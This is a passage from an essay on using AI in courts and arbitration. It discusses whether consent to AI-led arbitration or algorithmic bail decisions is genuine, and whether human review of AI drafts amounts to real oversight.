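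The result for Black liberals shows that averages can mislead. A court that surveyed the whole public could conclude that its procedure had solved the fairness problem, even though a group with particular reason to care about biased bail decisions still disagreed. Black liberals may distrust the human reviewer as well as the algorithm, though the experiments do not establish the reason. The participants were also judging other people's cases, and someone who has just lost their own may examine what the judge did more closely.

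### When the parties choose automation

People who disagree about what is best for everyone can sometimes let those affected choose for themselves. The American Arbitration Association lets the parties to small construction disputes choose its AI arbitrator. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the idea is to "let the AI lead" while the human's role is to "review and validate the AI's output".

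Consenting to an AI-led decision makes the most sense when a human decision would cost too much. Suppose a roofer claims $9,000 from a builder and a conventional arbitrator would charge $4,000. Without an AI-led decision, the roofer may drop the claim and the dispute would go undecided. Both sides can also check the AI's summary of their arguments before it drafts the award. If they understand the process and prefer a quick decision to a slow one, the arrangement seems to wrong no one.

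Whether the parties' choice is real depends on when and how they make it. A builder could put the AI arbitrator into its standard contract, which the roofer signs months before any dispute because he needs the work. The builder may use the service fifty times a year and learn which arguments succeed, while the roofer uses it once. If the roofer instead agreed after the dispute arose, when a human arbitrator was also available at a price he could afford, his consent would be much better evidence that he wanted the AI.

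The parties have also consented to review by a trained human, as the service promises. If he approves every draft unread, they have not received what they agreed to. The Quebec case raised a similar problem, because the parties had chosen an arbitrator and were entitled to his own reasoned decision. Allowing the AI to lead lowers the standard of human involvement, but a standard still applies.

It is harder to decide whether criminal defendants should be allowed to choose a decision by software. The law already lets them give up important protections, including the whole trial if they plead guilty, which is a reason to allow this choice too. But if the burglary suspect can have the software's answer today or wait in jail until Monday for a judge, he will probably take the software whatever he thinks of it. The court would be using a delay it caused to obtain his consent.

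A court could reduce this pressure by letting software release people but never detain them. Defendants in clear cases would go home at once, and a judge would hear the rest. But the judge would know that the software had not released any of the defendants in front of her, which could influence her much as a "high risk" label does. The prosecution and any victim would also have an interest in the decision, and they would not have consented to letting software make it.

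### Where the positions part

If experiments showed that an AI system was as accurate as the best bail judge, as lenient and no easier to persuade, McCallum's argument would support using it, and so would anyone who judges courts by their results. Someone who believes that only a fellow citizen may jail the burglary suspect would still object. More experiments cannot resolve this disagreement, but they can show how much accuracy, if any, a society gives up by keeping human judges.

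People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. To a formalist, a judge who avoids the Kansas cap in a Wyoming court has broken the law, and GPT-5's perfect record is an achievement. To some realists, her refusal to apply the cap is one of the reasons for having judges, and GPT-5's record shows what it lacks. Legislatures can settle part of this dispute by deciding where to set fixed rules and where to leave room for judgment, but people would still disagree about whether judges should follow a fixed rule when the result is unjust.

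The dispute between Green and the defenders of oversight is mostly about facts. Both sides want real checking, because when a judge signs forty drafts unread, the defendants get no human decision and the tool's errors go uncorrected. They disagree about whether ordinary judges with ordinary caseloads can do much better than that. A court could answer this for its own judges and tools by measuring how many errors the judges catch and how many they add. Someone who believes that only humans should judge can still agree with Green that most rules on human oversight don't achieve it.

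Whether the parties can agree to let an AI decide their case depends on whom the human judge serves. If her role is only to protect the parties, a roofer and a builder who both want an AI decision should be free to have one. If she also serves the public, by explaining the law in open court and limiting what the state can do to people, the parties cannot waive that role on everyone's behalf. The public interest is much greater in a decision to keep a man in jail before his trial than in a private dispute over a roof, even if the man has consented to an AI decision.
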